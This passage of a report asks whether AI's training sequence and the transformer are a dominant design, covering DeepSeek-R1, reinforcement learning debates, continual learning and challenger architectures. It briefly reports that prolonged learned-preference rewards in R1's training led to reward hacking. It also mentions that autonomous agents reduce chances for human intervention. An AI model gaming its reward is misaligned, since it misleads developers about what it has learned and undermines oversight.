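*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave the first detailed public account of this method at large scale. OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 in 2024 without explaining its training. The DeepSeek team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained version of DeepSeek V3, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. They rewarded correct answers and the use of a set format that separated the reasoning from the answer. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per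 question.

The score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. It scored 86.7 per cent when the researchers had it answer each question repeatedly and took the most common answer. Its answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had given it examples of checking its own work.

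R1-Zero was still a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese within a single answer and was weak outside reasoning tasks. The team went back to several alternating training stages to build R1. The table gives scores in per cent after each stage for competition mathematics, for following exact instructions (IF-Eval), and for how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's (AlpacaEval 2.0).

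| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1: fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2: reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3: fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, stage 4: reinforcement learning on all kinds of task | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

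R1-Zero already had most of the mathematical skill, while the later stages made the model usable. Preference methods were still used but were no longer central. In stage 4, the team brought back learned preference rewards for general requests, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

R1-Zero shows that developers can drop one part of post-training and still get strong reasoning, but not that they can drop pretraining. Guo and colleagues point out that the base model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

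### New stages and a larger share of compute

While the second half was changing, developers added a stage between the two halves. The term "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025). Definitions vary, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes a phase that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training, with extra code, mathematics and instructions mixed into general text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that it was widely used in leading systems, where developers also use it to lengthen the text a model can handle.

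The success of reinforcement learning can depend on the mid-training that comes before it. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) cites Llama models that responded poorly to reinforcement learning until researchers gave them two rounds of mid-training, after which they matched Qwen models in mathematics.

Reinforcement learning has also taken a growing share of the computation. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists about 2.66 million processor-hours for pretraining and about 5,000 for post-training, which is 0.2 per cent as much. R1 and R1-Zero together took 147,000 hours on the same type of chip, or about 5.5 per cent of the pretraining figure. Guo and colleagues value those hours at $294,000. By July 2025 xAI was describing the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4 as comparable in scale to pretraining, though it published no breakdown.

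The right size for this share is less clear. In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning in a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. But *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which reinforcement learning's best share rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most. Neither result comes from a commercial-grade system.

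Because of these changes, whether the sequence passes Anderson and Tushman's test of four years' dominance depends, as with the transformer, on how finely it is described. Described as pretraining followed by some kind of shaping, it dates from 2018 and very probably passes, although nobody has counted its share of training runs. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks spread only in 2025, so a description that includes it cannot pass before 2029.

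### Whether pretraining is the core

If the sequence is a dominant design, one of its halves may still be more central than the other. By the estimates in the pleiotropy matrix, a change of post-training method affects three or four of the five functions, so post-training is not peripheral. But that count doesn't show which half depends on the other. A developer can redo post-training without changing the base model, whereas a new base model means doing all the post-training again. For R1, DeepSeek's team started both rounds of supervised fine-tuning from V3-Base, so the third stage used examples from the earlier stages but not their weights. They also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models that other companies had pretrained.

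Shen and colleagues measured this dependence by running reinforcement learning from many starting points. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the loss at the end of pretraining predicted how well a model would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster. The same pattern appeared when the team trained a billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

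In Murmann and Frenken's terms, pretraining therefore ranks above post-training in the hierarchy of control. This ranking may matter less to users. V3-Base and R1-Zero share the same pretraining, but V3-Base solves about a sixth of the competition problems at the first attempt, while R1-Zero solves more than three quarters.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Pretraining would be the core in a stronger sense if reinforcement learning could only bring out what the base model already knew. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current methods do little more than this. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success, then

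pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but base models solved more with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. In another test, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256)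 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's reasoning, did improve results at every number of attempts, so post-training can add abilities if the new knowledge comes from outside the model.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses, since a model that tries 256 times may reach the right number through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that reinforcement learning then helped at every value of k. The objection is weaker for programming, where guesses will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues had also checked some reasoning by hand. Among the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved, the base model had at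 least one sound argument for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the competition problems the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but that is too few problems to support a conclusion.

Other researchers have tried to explain when training shrinks a model's abilities and when it expands them. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first concentrates on answers that already earn rewards, which narrows the model's range, and may widen that range if it continues long enough. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that the current training recipe mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this limit to the rule that a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, since it gives only wrong answers to problems just beyond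 its ability. A curriculum that starts with easier problems is meant to avoid this.

The chess study supports a position between the two camps. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves the model had almost never made, but it also reinforced wrong ones. For the larger models, the success rate within 16 attempts barely improved and sometimes fell.

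Part of the disagreement is about what it means to lack an ability. If a base model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, it needs almost 7,000 attempts for an even chance of finding it, and a test with 256 attempts will miss it 97 per cent of the time. One person can say that training taught the model to solve the problem, and another that the solution was there all along. The first description is more useful to a user who gets one answer, but the second is useful to a developer deciding how to spend a budget, because it implies that training may have nothing to strengthen in a weak base model.

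The evidence supports Yue and colleagues for the methods and scales they tested. They limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that better exploration or many-step interaction with an environment might change it. They left open whether much longer training would change it too. But this dispute affects only the relative importance of the two halves, because both sides start with a pretrained model.

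### Learning after deployment

The sequence normally ends when the developer releases the model and its weights stop changing. A system that kept learning from its work would have no such end point. Whether this would break the sequence depends on where the learning takes place.

Some systems leave the model and its training sequence unchanged and store what they learn outside the network. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that turn feedback on each task into short written lessons, store them, and look them up when relevant. When the agents were told only whether they had succeeded, they scored 1.6 times as high as a baseline that could look up a fixed set of documents. When they also saw the correct solution after a failure, they scored 2.6 times as high and solved 22 of 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. The stored lessons also helped other models.

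Other researchers add a stage to the training sequence after the model is finished. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), researchers kept updating an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through 1,500 interactions with simulated or recorded preferences that changed every 500 interactions. The model adapted to each new set of preferences without losing the earlier ones. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) use a second network to write a small set of extra weights for each user and revise them as new conversations arrive. The computing resources this takes don't grow with the length of the history. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares learning by storing text with learning by changing weights, and recommends studying them together because reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses the experience it has stored.

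A developer who updates a released model also loses some advantages of keeping it fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Test results, safety reviews and approvals all refer to one particular set of weights, so any change calls them into question. The paper proposes a way of learning that leaves the released file unchanged. In the theory's terms, the loss of certification is a switching cost, which is a better reason to suspect lock-in than the sequence's popularity. However, it discourages changes to the point at which training stops, not to the order of the stages before it.

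### The "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, question the first half of the sequence. They argue that AI is running out of human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that imitation cannot produce discoveries people have not yet made. They expect future agents to learn mostly from data the agents generate by acting in the world. These agents would operate over long streams of experience instead of in short conversations, and would learn from measured results, such as exam marks or the strength of a material, instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

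Their best evidence comes from systems that generated most or all of their own training data. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, began with about 100,000 formal proofs built up from human work, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and found strategies that changed how people play.

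If language models followed AlphaZero, pretraining on human data would disappear and the sequence would end. But a board game has few legal moves and a clear winner, so even a beginner playing itself gets a result to learn from. A language model writing random tokens does not. If language models followed AlphaProof, the order would stay the same, but examples from experience would outnumber those from people by a thousand to one. Pretraining would then be a short preparation, and most of the design effort would go into environments and rewards.

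Silver and Sutton consider today's technology a sufficient foundation, so agents need not start from nothing, and they count adaptation through text in a model's context as learning. They also expect some dangers to grow, since agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. But an agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour worries people and change that behaviour.

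The latest results give them some support but don't settle the matter. *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (IBTimes UK, 30 November 2026) reported that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had found for itself, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal. That shows a model can collect useful training data in one kind of environment, but learning language there would be a much larger task.

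### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

A third group of researchers wants to move the second half of the training sequence into the first. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before predicting each token of ordinary text and rewarded it when the prediction was right. This turns any document into a checkable task. But *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* objects that the method uses too much computation and needs a base model that can already reason. Despite its name, the method is therefore an additional stage after ordinary pretraining.

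*RLP* (2025) applies a similar idea to the last phase of pretraining. Its reward is the amount by which a piece of reasoning increases the log probability of the text that follows. For example, reasoning that raises the probability of the next token from 0.25 to 0.5 earns a reward of 0.69. The method needs no answer key and gives a reward at every position. It raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight mathematics and science tests by 19 per cent. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) puts reinforcement learning in the middle stage. Both still begin with a long period of plain text prediction.

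Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, go further and argue that the stages are not fundamental. They show that a suitable form of reinforcement learning can use the same loss as pretraining:

loss = −average of w × log p(token)

Only the weight w differs between sources of data. It is 1 for every token of ordinary text. For a demonstration, it is 1 for the answer and 0 for the question. For an answer the model wrote itself, it is 0 if the answer is wrong and 1 divided by the share of correct answers if it is right. When 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has a weight of 4. Under this scheme, a developer decides which data to use, in what proportions and when, instead of changing algorithms between stages. The usual sequence is the special case in which the proportions change abruptly.

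To test the idea, Song and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked puzzles. The staged version used the text, then the puzzles, then reinforcement learning. The unified version mixed the puzzles into the last part of pretraining and kept using them during reinforcement learning. For the same total computation, the unified version solved more puzzles, both on the first attempt and within 16 attempts. The researchers also report that mixing helps a model keep its earlier abilities and makes it a better starting point for learning new tasks.

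Unified training is the most direct challenge to the sequence because it replaces the boundaries between stages with a gradual transition. It would make "pretraining, then post-training" a poor description of how developers work. However, the unified runs still had to begin with billions of tokens of general text and bring in the model's own answers late, because wrong answers get a weight of zero and a model that produces only wrong answers can't learn from them. A developer could refute the broader claim that learning widely from existing data comes first by training a competitive general model that learned from rewards before doing so, or without doing so at all.

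## The view that no level is fixed yet

Mixing the stages of training would still leave developers with a neural network trained by gradient descent. Other researchers expect developers to replace the present approach more completely. None of those discussed here writes about dominant designs. In the theory's terms, their view could mean either that AI developers are still choosing among designs, as car makers were around 1900, or that they have settled on a design they will later abandon.

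The first claim has little support for language models, since all 93 of the 2026 models in Raschka's gallery use attention. The second could be true even if one design were completely dominant, because a design can be a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse even though a very different design would be better.

### Too little exploration

Llion Jones, who helped invent the transformer, made this argument at the TED AI conference in San Francisco, as VentureBeat reported. He compared AI research to a search algorithm, which can exploit, by improving the best solution it has found, or explore, by trying unfamiliar ones. An algorithm that exploits too much gets stuck with a mediocre solution. Jones said AI research is "almost certainly in that situation". Investors want returns, and researchers choose safe projects because they assume that three or four other groups are already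 doing the same work.

He also pointed to the years just before the transformer, when researchers kept adjusting recurrent networks for small gains that soon stopped mattering. He thinks the transformer's success makes the problem worse, because more people would look for a replacement if it worked less well.

Researchers could explore too little even if each of them chooses sensibly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a year of work on the transformer yields an improvement worth 1, while a year spent on new architectures has a 1 per cent chance of finding one worth 500. The search is worth 5 on average. But if rivals copy the new design and its inventor keeps only a tenth of the value, the search is worth only 0.5 to the inventor, who will stay with the transformer. Jones wants researchers to explore more and to share what they find. Sharing would help the field but would also reduce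 how much of the value the inventor keeps.

This is a good argument that the field explores too little, and it fits the narrowing of research that Klinger and colleagues measured. It doesn't show that a better design exists. The change from recurrent networks to transformers kept neural networks and gradient descent, so it is a precedent only for replacing an architecture. Jones's own company, Sakana AI, has developed a "continuous thought machine", which adds brain-like synchronisation to a neural network.

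### LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes

Yann LeCun, whose 1989 digit reader Karpathy rebuilt, left Meta in late 2025 to work on a different kind of AI. He considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports. One of his arguments, which he has made in talks since 2023, is that errors build up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

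(1 − e)ⁿ

When e is 1 per cent, the formula gives 37 per cent after 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. But it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, which is a poor assumption for reasoning models such as R1-Zero that check their own work.

LeCun's other argument is about what a model should predict. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that an agent needs a world model, which predicts the results of its actions so that it can plan. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a learned summary of the next observation instead. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the loss for a recent version, which in simplified notation is

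loss = average of ‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

The encoder E turns an observation o into a list of numbers. The predictor P takes that list and an action a and estimates the encoding of the next observation, o′. An encoder that gave every observation the same numbers would make the first term zero without learning anything, so R penalises encoders that do this. To plan, the system searches for a series of actions whose predicted result is near the encoding of its goal.

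This can save a lot of computation. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a version for robots, needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, while a system that generates pixels needs about 4 minutes under comparable conditions. In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero said they had shown that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (covered in Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, 2026). A better internal picture does not yet make a better product, though, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from LeCun's own circle in which current JEPA models remain brittle.

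Richard Sutton objects to deep learning itself, which he calls "weak and inefficient" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. His main reason is the big world hypothesis, which he and his former student Khurram Javed explain in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation and has to be updated as circumstances change. A model with fixed weights cannot do this, however large it is.

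Ordinary backpropagation also works poorly when a network is updated indefinitely. In 2024 Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of image-classification tasks, and its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps the usual gradient steps but regularly resets a few of the units that contribute least.

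Sutton's plan for a complete agent, called Oak, also keeps learned weights. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines it. Each weight has its own step size, which the agent learns, and the agent builds abstractions in five steps. A household robot might notice a feature such as an open door, set itself the task of opening doors, learn a way to do so, learn what usually follows, and then use that knowledge in planning. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, Sutton says Oak is out of reach until researchers have a reliable way for deep networks to keep learning without forgetting. So his "fundamentally new ideas" would change much about how a network learns, but he still seems to want one that learns from gradients.

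Sutton calls large-scale pretraining a "dead end" for reaching superintelligence. He also said the same methods made ChatGPT possible, according to The Tech's (2026) report on his lecture at MIT in May. A design can be a dead end in this sense and still dominate the market for decades if it does what most buyers want.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a brain, makes the most radical case of the three. In his 2025 essay series *Foom & Doom*, he argued that language models get much of their ability by imitating people and will not reach superintelligence. Human brains invented language, science and technology without text to copy, which he takes as proof that a different learning algorithm can make such inventions without imitation. He expects researchers to find a fairly simple algorithm that does this, and guesses that they might need only 0 to 30 person-years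 to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence.

The brain is good evidence that another design is possible, but we can't infer much from it about how soon anyone will find one. Byrnes describes what the parts of such a system would do, including a learned world model and a separate source of rewards. He doesn't require layers trained by backpropagation, so the successor he describes could replace even gradient descent.

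### Hires and new companies in 2026

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, another inventor of the transformer, left his job co-leading Google's Gemini models to join OpenAI. He praised both teams and did not mention architecture in the announcement quoted in Moyo's *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (2026). But OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said Shazeer would lead architecture research, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026).

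That article treats the move as the start of a search for the transformer's successor, but this is the outlet's interpretation, not Shazeer's. His record could equally suggest that he means to keep improving the transformer, since he worked on mixtures of experts and introduced SwiGLU, both of which improved it from within. As a reason to look beyond the transformer, the article cites a Google DeepMind paper, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, which argues that a plain transformer is good at looking back over a text but poor at keeping track of a changing state. In a guessing game, for example, it may give contradictory hints about the number it is supposed to have chosen.

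Jerry Tworek, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, used to believe that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought general AI might arrive the next year. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that he changed his mind because models kept improving on tasks researchers had defined in advance but did not learn from their failures in the less predictable world outside the laboratory. In another interview, summarised by 许 in *人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, he still called reinforcement learning a necessary step.

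Tworek's new company, Core Automation, does not insist on abandoning the transformer either. Its other founder, Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Gemini, argues that transformers have too little depth, because information passes through at most about a hundred layers before the model must produce a token. Reasoning in words works around this limit. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can perform up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence, but it has to write the tokens one after another, which is slow and expensive. Anil also wants an architecture designed for pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

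Other researchers founded companies on more distinctive designs. David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, Kahn (2026) reported in January in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describes the company's goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, with no pretraining. In July Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They hope to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

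LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. That is a lot for an approach with no established product, and it shows that investors will fund alternatives to language models. But it is small compared with the incumbents' budgets. OpenAI reportedly spent about $34 billion in 2025, and at that rate AMI's entire sum would last about 11 days. On this evidence, Jones is right that exploitation receives far more money than exploration, although an established product would cost more to run almost regardless of how research effort was divided.

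### What the challengers would replace

Calling a system "post-transformer" does not show how much of the present design it would change. BDH, from the company Pathway, is a good example. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience". The latest version, which Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe, solves puzzles in two phases. It first reads some worked examples and uses each one, D, to update a memory S:

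Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

It then works on the new puzzle by applying the same function to an internal state H many times, without writing out its reasoning:

H₍ᵣ₊₁₎ = F(Hᵣ, S)

BDH-CQ's weights stay fixed throughout. The 150-million-parameter model solved 29.5 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which tests whether a system can infer a rule for changing coloured grids from a few examples. Engdahl and colleagues put the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT 5.6 Luna on its low setting scored 34.2 per cent and, after a price cut in July, would cost about 11 times as much per puzzle.

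The comparison favours BDH-CQ because it sets the hardware cost of a small, specialised system against the retail price of a general model. The paper also reports a run at the standard setting that had the same 29.5 per cent score but cost $0.00265 per puzzle, which would reduce the advantage to about three times. The system sorted up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but with eight bars only 1 of 24 outputs was correct. Engdahl and colleagues report that larger versions, with 1 to 600 billion parameters, improve with scale much as transformers do, but they give no figures for this.

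Neural operators change the transformer in another way. They learn to turn one function into another, such as the temperature across a chip now into the temperature a moment later. One common type replaces attention with a step that splits its input into waves of different lengths, multiplies each by learned weights and adds the results back together. Anima Anandkumar, who helped develop the method, co-founded Accelerated Understanding, whose model can reportedly take in 5 trillion units of data at once, about 5 million times as many as leading language models (凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026)). The figure comes from the company, and a reading at one point in a physical grid is not equivalent to a word. A cube with about 17,100 points along each side contains 5 trillion. In earlier weather research, her team matched the accuracy of conventional forecasting methods.

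Text diffusion models replace only left-to-right generation. They start with masked text and fill in many tokens at each step. LLaDA, a transformer that Nie and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 8 billion parameters and performed about as well as Llama 3 at the same size. Mercury Coder Mini, a commercial transformer from the same year, generated 1,109 tokens per second on a single H100 processor.

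AXIOM, which Heins and colleagues described in 2025, is one of the few challengers that don't use neural networks. It represents the objects in a game with simple probability distributions and updates them by Bayesian inference, without gradient descent. It learned several simple video games within 10,000 steps of play, but no one has shown that it can handle language.

The table sorts these challengers by the level they would replace, from most general to most specific. The placements are this report's own. Evolution strategies would come just below AXIOM because they replace gradient descent but keep the network.

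| Challenger | Most general level it would replace | What it has shown | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | Neural networks | Learned simple games within 10,000 steps | Learning from data |
| Ineffable's superlearner | Training sequence | A goal, with no published system | Reinforcement learning |
| Sutton's Oak | Training sequence | An outline; one component, continual backpropagation, works in small tests | Neural networks, gradient steps |
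| LeCun's world models | Training sequence (what the first stage predicts) | Planned an action in 16 seconds instead of 4 minutes | Neural networks, gradient descent and, in V-JEPA 2, transformers |
| Neural operators | Transformer | Matched conventional weather forecasts; 5 trillion data units at once (company figure) | Neural networks, gradient descent |
| Pathway's BDH | Transformer | 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.0007 to $0.0027 per puzzle | Neural networks, a form of attention, fixed weights after training |
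| Text diffusion | Writing one token at a time | Matched Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters; 1,109 tokens per second | Transformer, gradient descent, training sequence |
| TypeSafe AI's Jev | Unclear | Launched in September 2026 | Unclear |

Jev is hard to place in the hierarchy. *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic* (Daws, 2026) describes it as a model for automating decisions inside software, but many different designs could do that. BDH-CQ probably uses gradient descent, but this has not been confirmed because Pathway has kept the training recipe private.

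At least five of the eight challengers keep neural networks, and only AXIOM clearly drops them. The challengers mostly dispute more specific levels, and they disagree about which of those should change. For example, developers would still pretrain transformers on text if text diffusion succeeded, but they might predict text without softmax attention if Pathway did. Together, the challengers make every level below the neural network look uncertain, but they do not make the neural network itself look much less secure.

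Neural operators also belong to a different class of product from chatbots. They compete more with physics simulators, so their success would not displace the transformer in language models. The argument that AI developers are still choosing between designs is strongest for models of the physical world. *From Generation to Simulation* treats JEPA as one of several competing routes to such models. World Labs, another company in this field, has taken a more familiar route. Its *Atlas* (2026) describes the company's latest world model as a transformer pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data.

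### Successors that nobody can see yet

One reply is that the visible challengers are a biased sample. A team is more likely to attract money and staff if its design runs on existing chips, uses familiar software and makes sense to people trained in deep learning. Suppose half of all challengers keep neural networks and half do not, and that 80 per cent of the first group become visible but only 5 per cent of the second. About 94 per cent of visible challengers would then keep neural networks. A list of challengers drawn up in 2016 would also have missed the transformer.

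Secrecy adds to the problem. AMI Labs and World Labs reveal little about their product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Developers of closed language models may also be keeping new designs secret.

Tworek thinks nobody has replaced the transformer because alternatives were too difficult and expensive to test, which is another reason good designs may have stayed hidden. Researchers had to write difficult code and then win approval for a large training run, and many ideas were abandoned along the way. He expects AI coding agents to shorten some experiments from a month to a day. If he is right, more unusual designs should soon appear. But the agents can also speed up work on the transformer, so faster experiments won't necessarily narrow its lead.

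The bias is probably strongest against designs without neural networks or gradients, because these gain least from present chips and software. The table may therefore understate the threat to the most general levels, though it is a fairer guide to the transformer's rivals. However, the argument that gradient descent saves computation does not depend on counting challengers. A successor that nobody has found yet would still have to avoid the heavy computation of estimating gradients by trial and error, perhaps by giving parts of the system their own goals, as the brain may do.

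The possibility of such a successor is a reason to be less confident that any level is fixed, but it does not favour any particular replacement or date. Someone who holds this view could make it testable by predicting, for example, that by 2030 a system without neural networks will match leading language models on a broad set of tasks at a similar cost. Byrnes's version would be harder to check in time. If only a few person-years of work separate the first impressive result from superintelligence, observers might have little warning before the whole design changed.

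## Whether core parts are harder to replace than peripheral ones

Murmann and Frenken predict that a change to a core part will rarely succeed unless other parts change with it. Researchers can test this on the transformer without waiting for a successor, by replacing one part, retraining the model with everything else fixed, and checking whether it improves. Two large studies did this, in 2021 and 2026, though neither was designed to test the theory.

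### The 2021 comparison

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, compared more than 40 modifications to the transformer proposed in its first few years. They started from a model with 223 million parameters and kept the training settings the same for nearly every version. They pretrained each version on web text, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarising and question answering. They separately trained each version to translate English into German. Most modifications brought no meaningful gain, although their inventors had reported one.

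Some of the modifications that helped were small changes, such as SwiGLU, which lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Others made the model slower or gave it more parameters, as mixtures of experts do. The rest came from researchers who had used the same software as Narang and colleagues, so a gain may depend on details of the code. To check for mistakes in their own versions, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the versions were correct.

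Sorting these results by component gives the prediction some support. Five versions replaced attention with another token mixer, either a convolution or a mixing pattern that does not compare queries with keys. All five did worse, with losses between 1.962 and 2.047, but they belong to only two families and so amount to fewer than five independent trials. Four more versions kept attention and added such a pattern to it, and their losses stayed close to the original. By contrast, of 11 new activation functions, five lowered the loss, five raised it and one made no difference.

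### The 2026 update

In May 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, testing 19 mostly newer modifications. They started with a 24-layer model that had 1.2 billion parameters and the usual parts of a recent transformer (grouped-query attention, rotary positions, RMSNorm and SwiGLU). They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens with AdamW and the same learning-rate schedule, using almost the same amount of computation. They then averaged each model's accuracy over 12 downstream tests of common sense, science, reading and similar skills.

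Two runs of the same design never score exactly the same, so the team first measured this noise. They trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points, and it scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 per cent. The mean is 48.29 and the standard deviation is 0.208. They expressed every other result as a distance from that mean:

z = (score − 48.29) / 0.208

The best modification, Softpick, scored 49.22 (z = 4.47). Six modifications had a z above 2, six had a z below −2, and seven were within the noise.

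A z above 2 is unusual in a single comparison, but among 19 comparisons some may exceed it by luck. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. Zhao and colleagues therefore also applied the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by 19 and so requires a probability below 0.26 per cent. Only Softpick and a modification called HybridNorm were significantly better under this test. Five of the six harmful modifications remained significantly worse.

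Even this test is less strict than it appears, because it treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. Comparing three Softpick runs directly with the three baseline runs gives a probability of 0.53 per cent, which would be strong evidence for a single comparison but misses the corrected threshold. HybridNorm had only one run at this size. There is much stronger evidence for the largest failures than for either success, because those failures are many times bigger than the noise.

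The team then trained the baseline and 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters and 28 layers, with the same recipe. Three of the modified models diverged, meaning that their calculations broke down during training. They included HybridNorm, one of the two modifications that had passed the strict test, which failed from all three random starting points, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Seven other promising modifications finished between 0.9 and 1.7 points above the baseline, although their ranking changed and Softpick fell to sixth. All seven were compared with a single baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, all seven gains would be overstated.

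### When loss hides a failure

The worst result came from replacing softmax with a sigmoid. Softmax divides a fixed total weight among positions, whereas a sigmoid gives each position its own score between 0 and 1. The loss rose by only 2.4 per cent, but average accuracy on the 12 tests fell from 48.3 to 32.2 per cent. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42 per cent to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model has to concentrate on one earlier word to do well on this test, and that the sigmoid spread its attention too widely.

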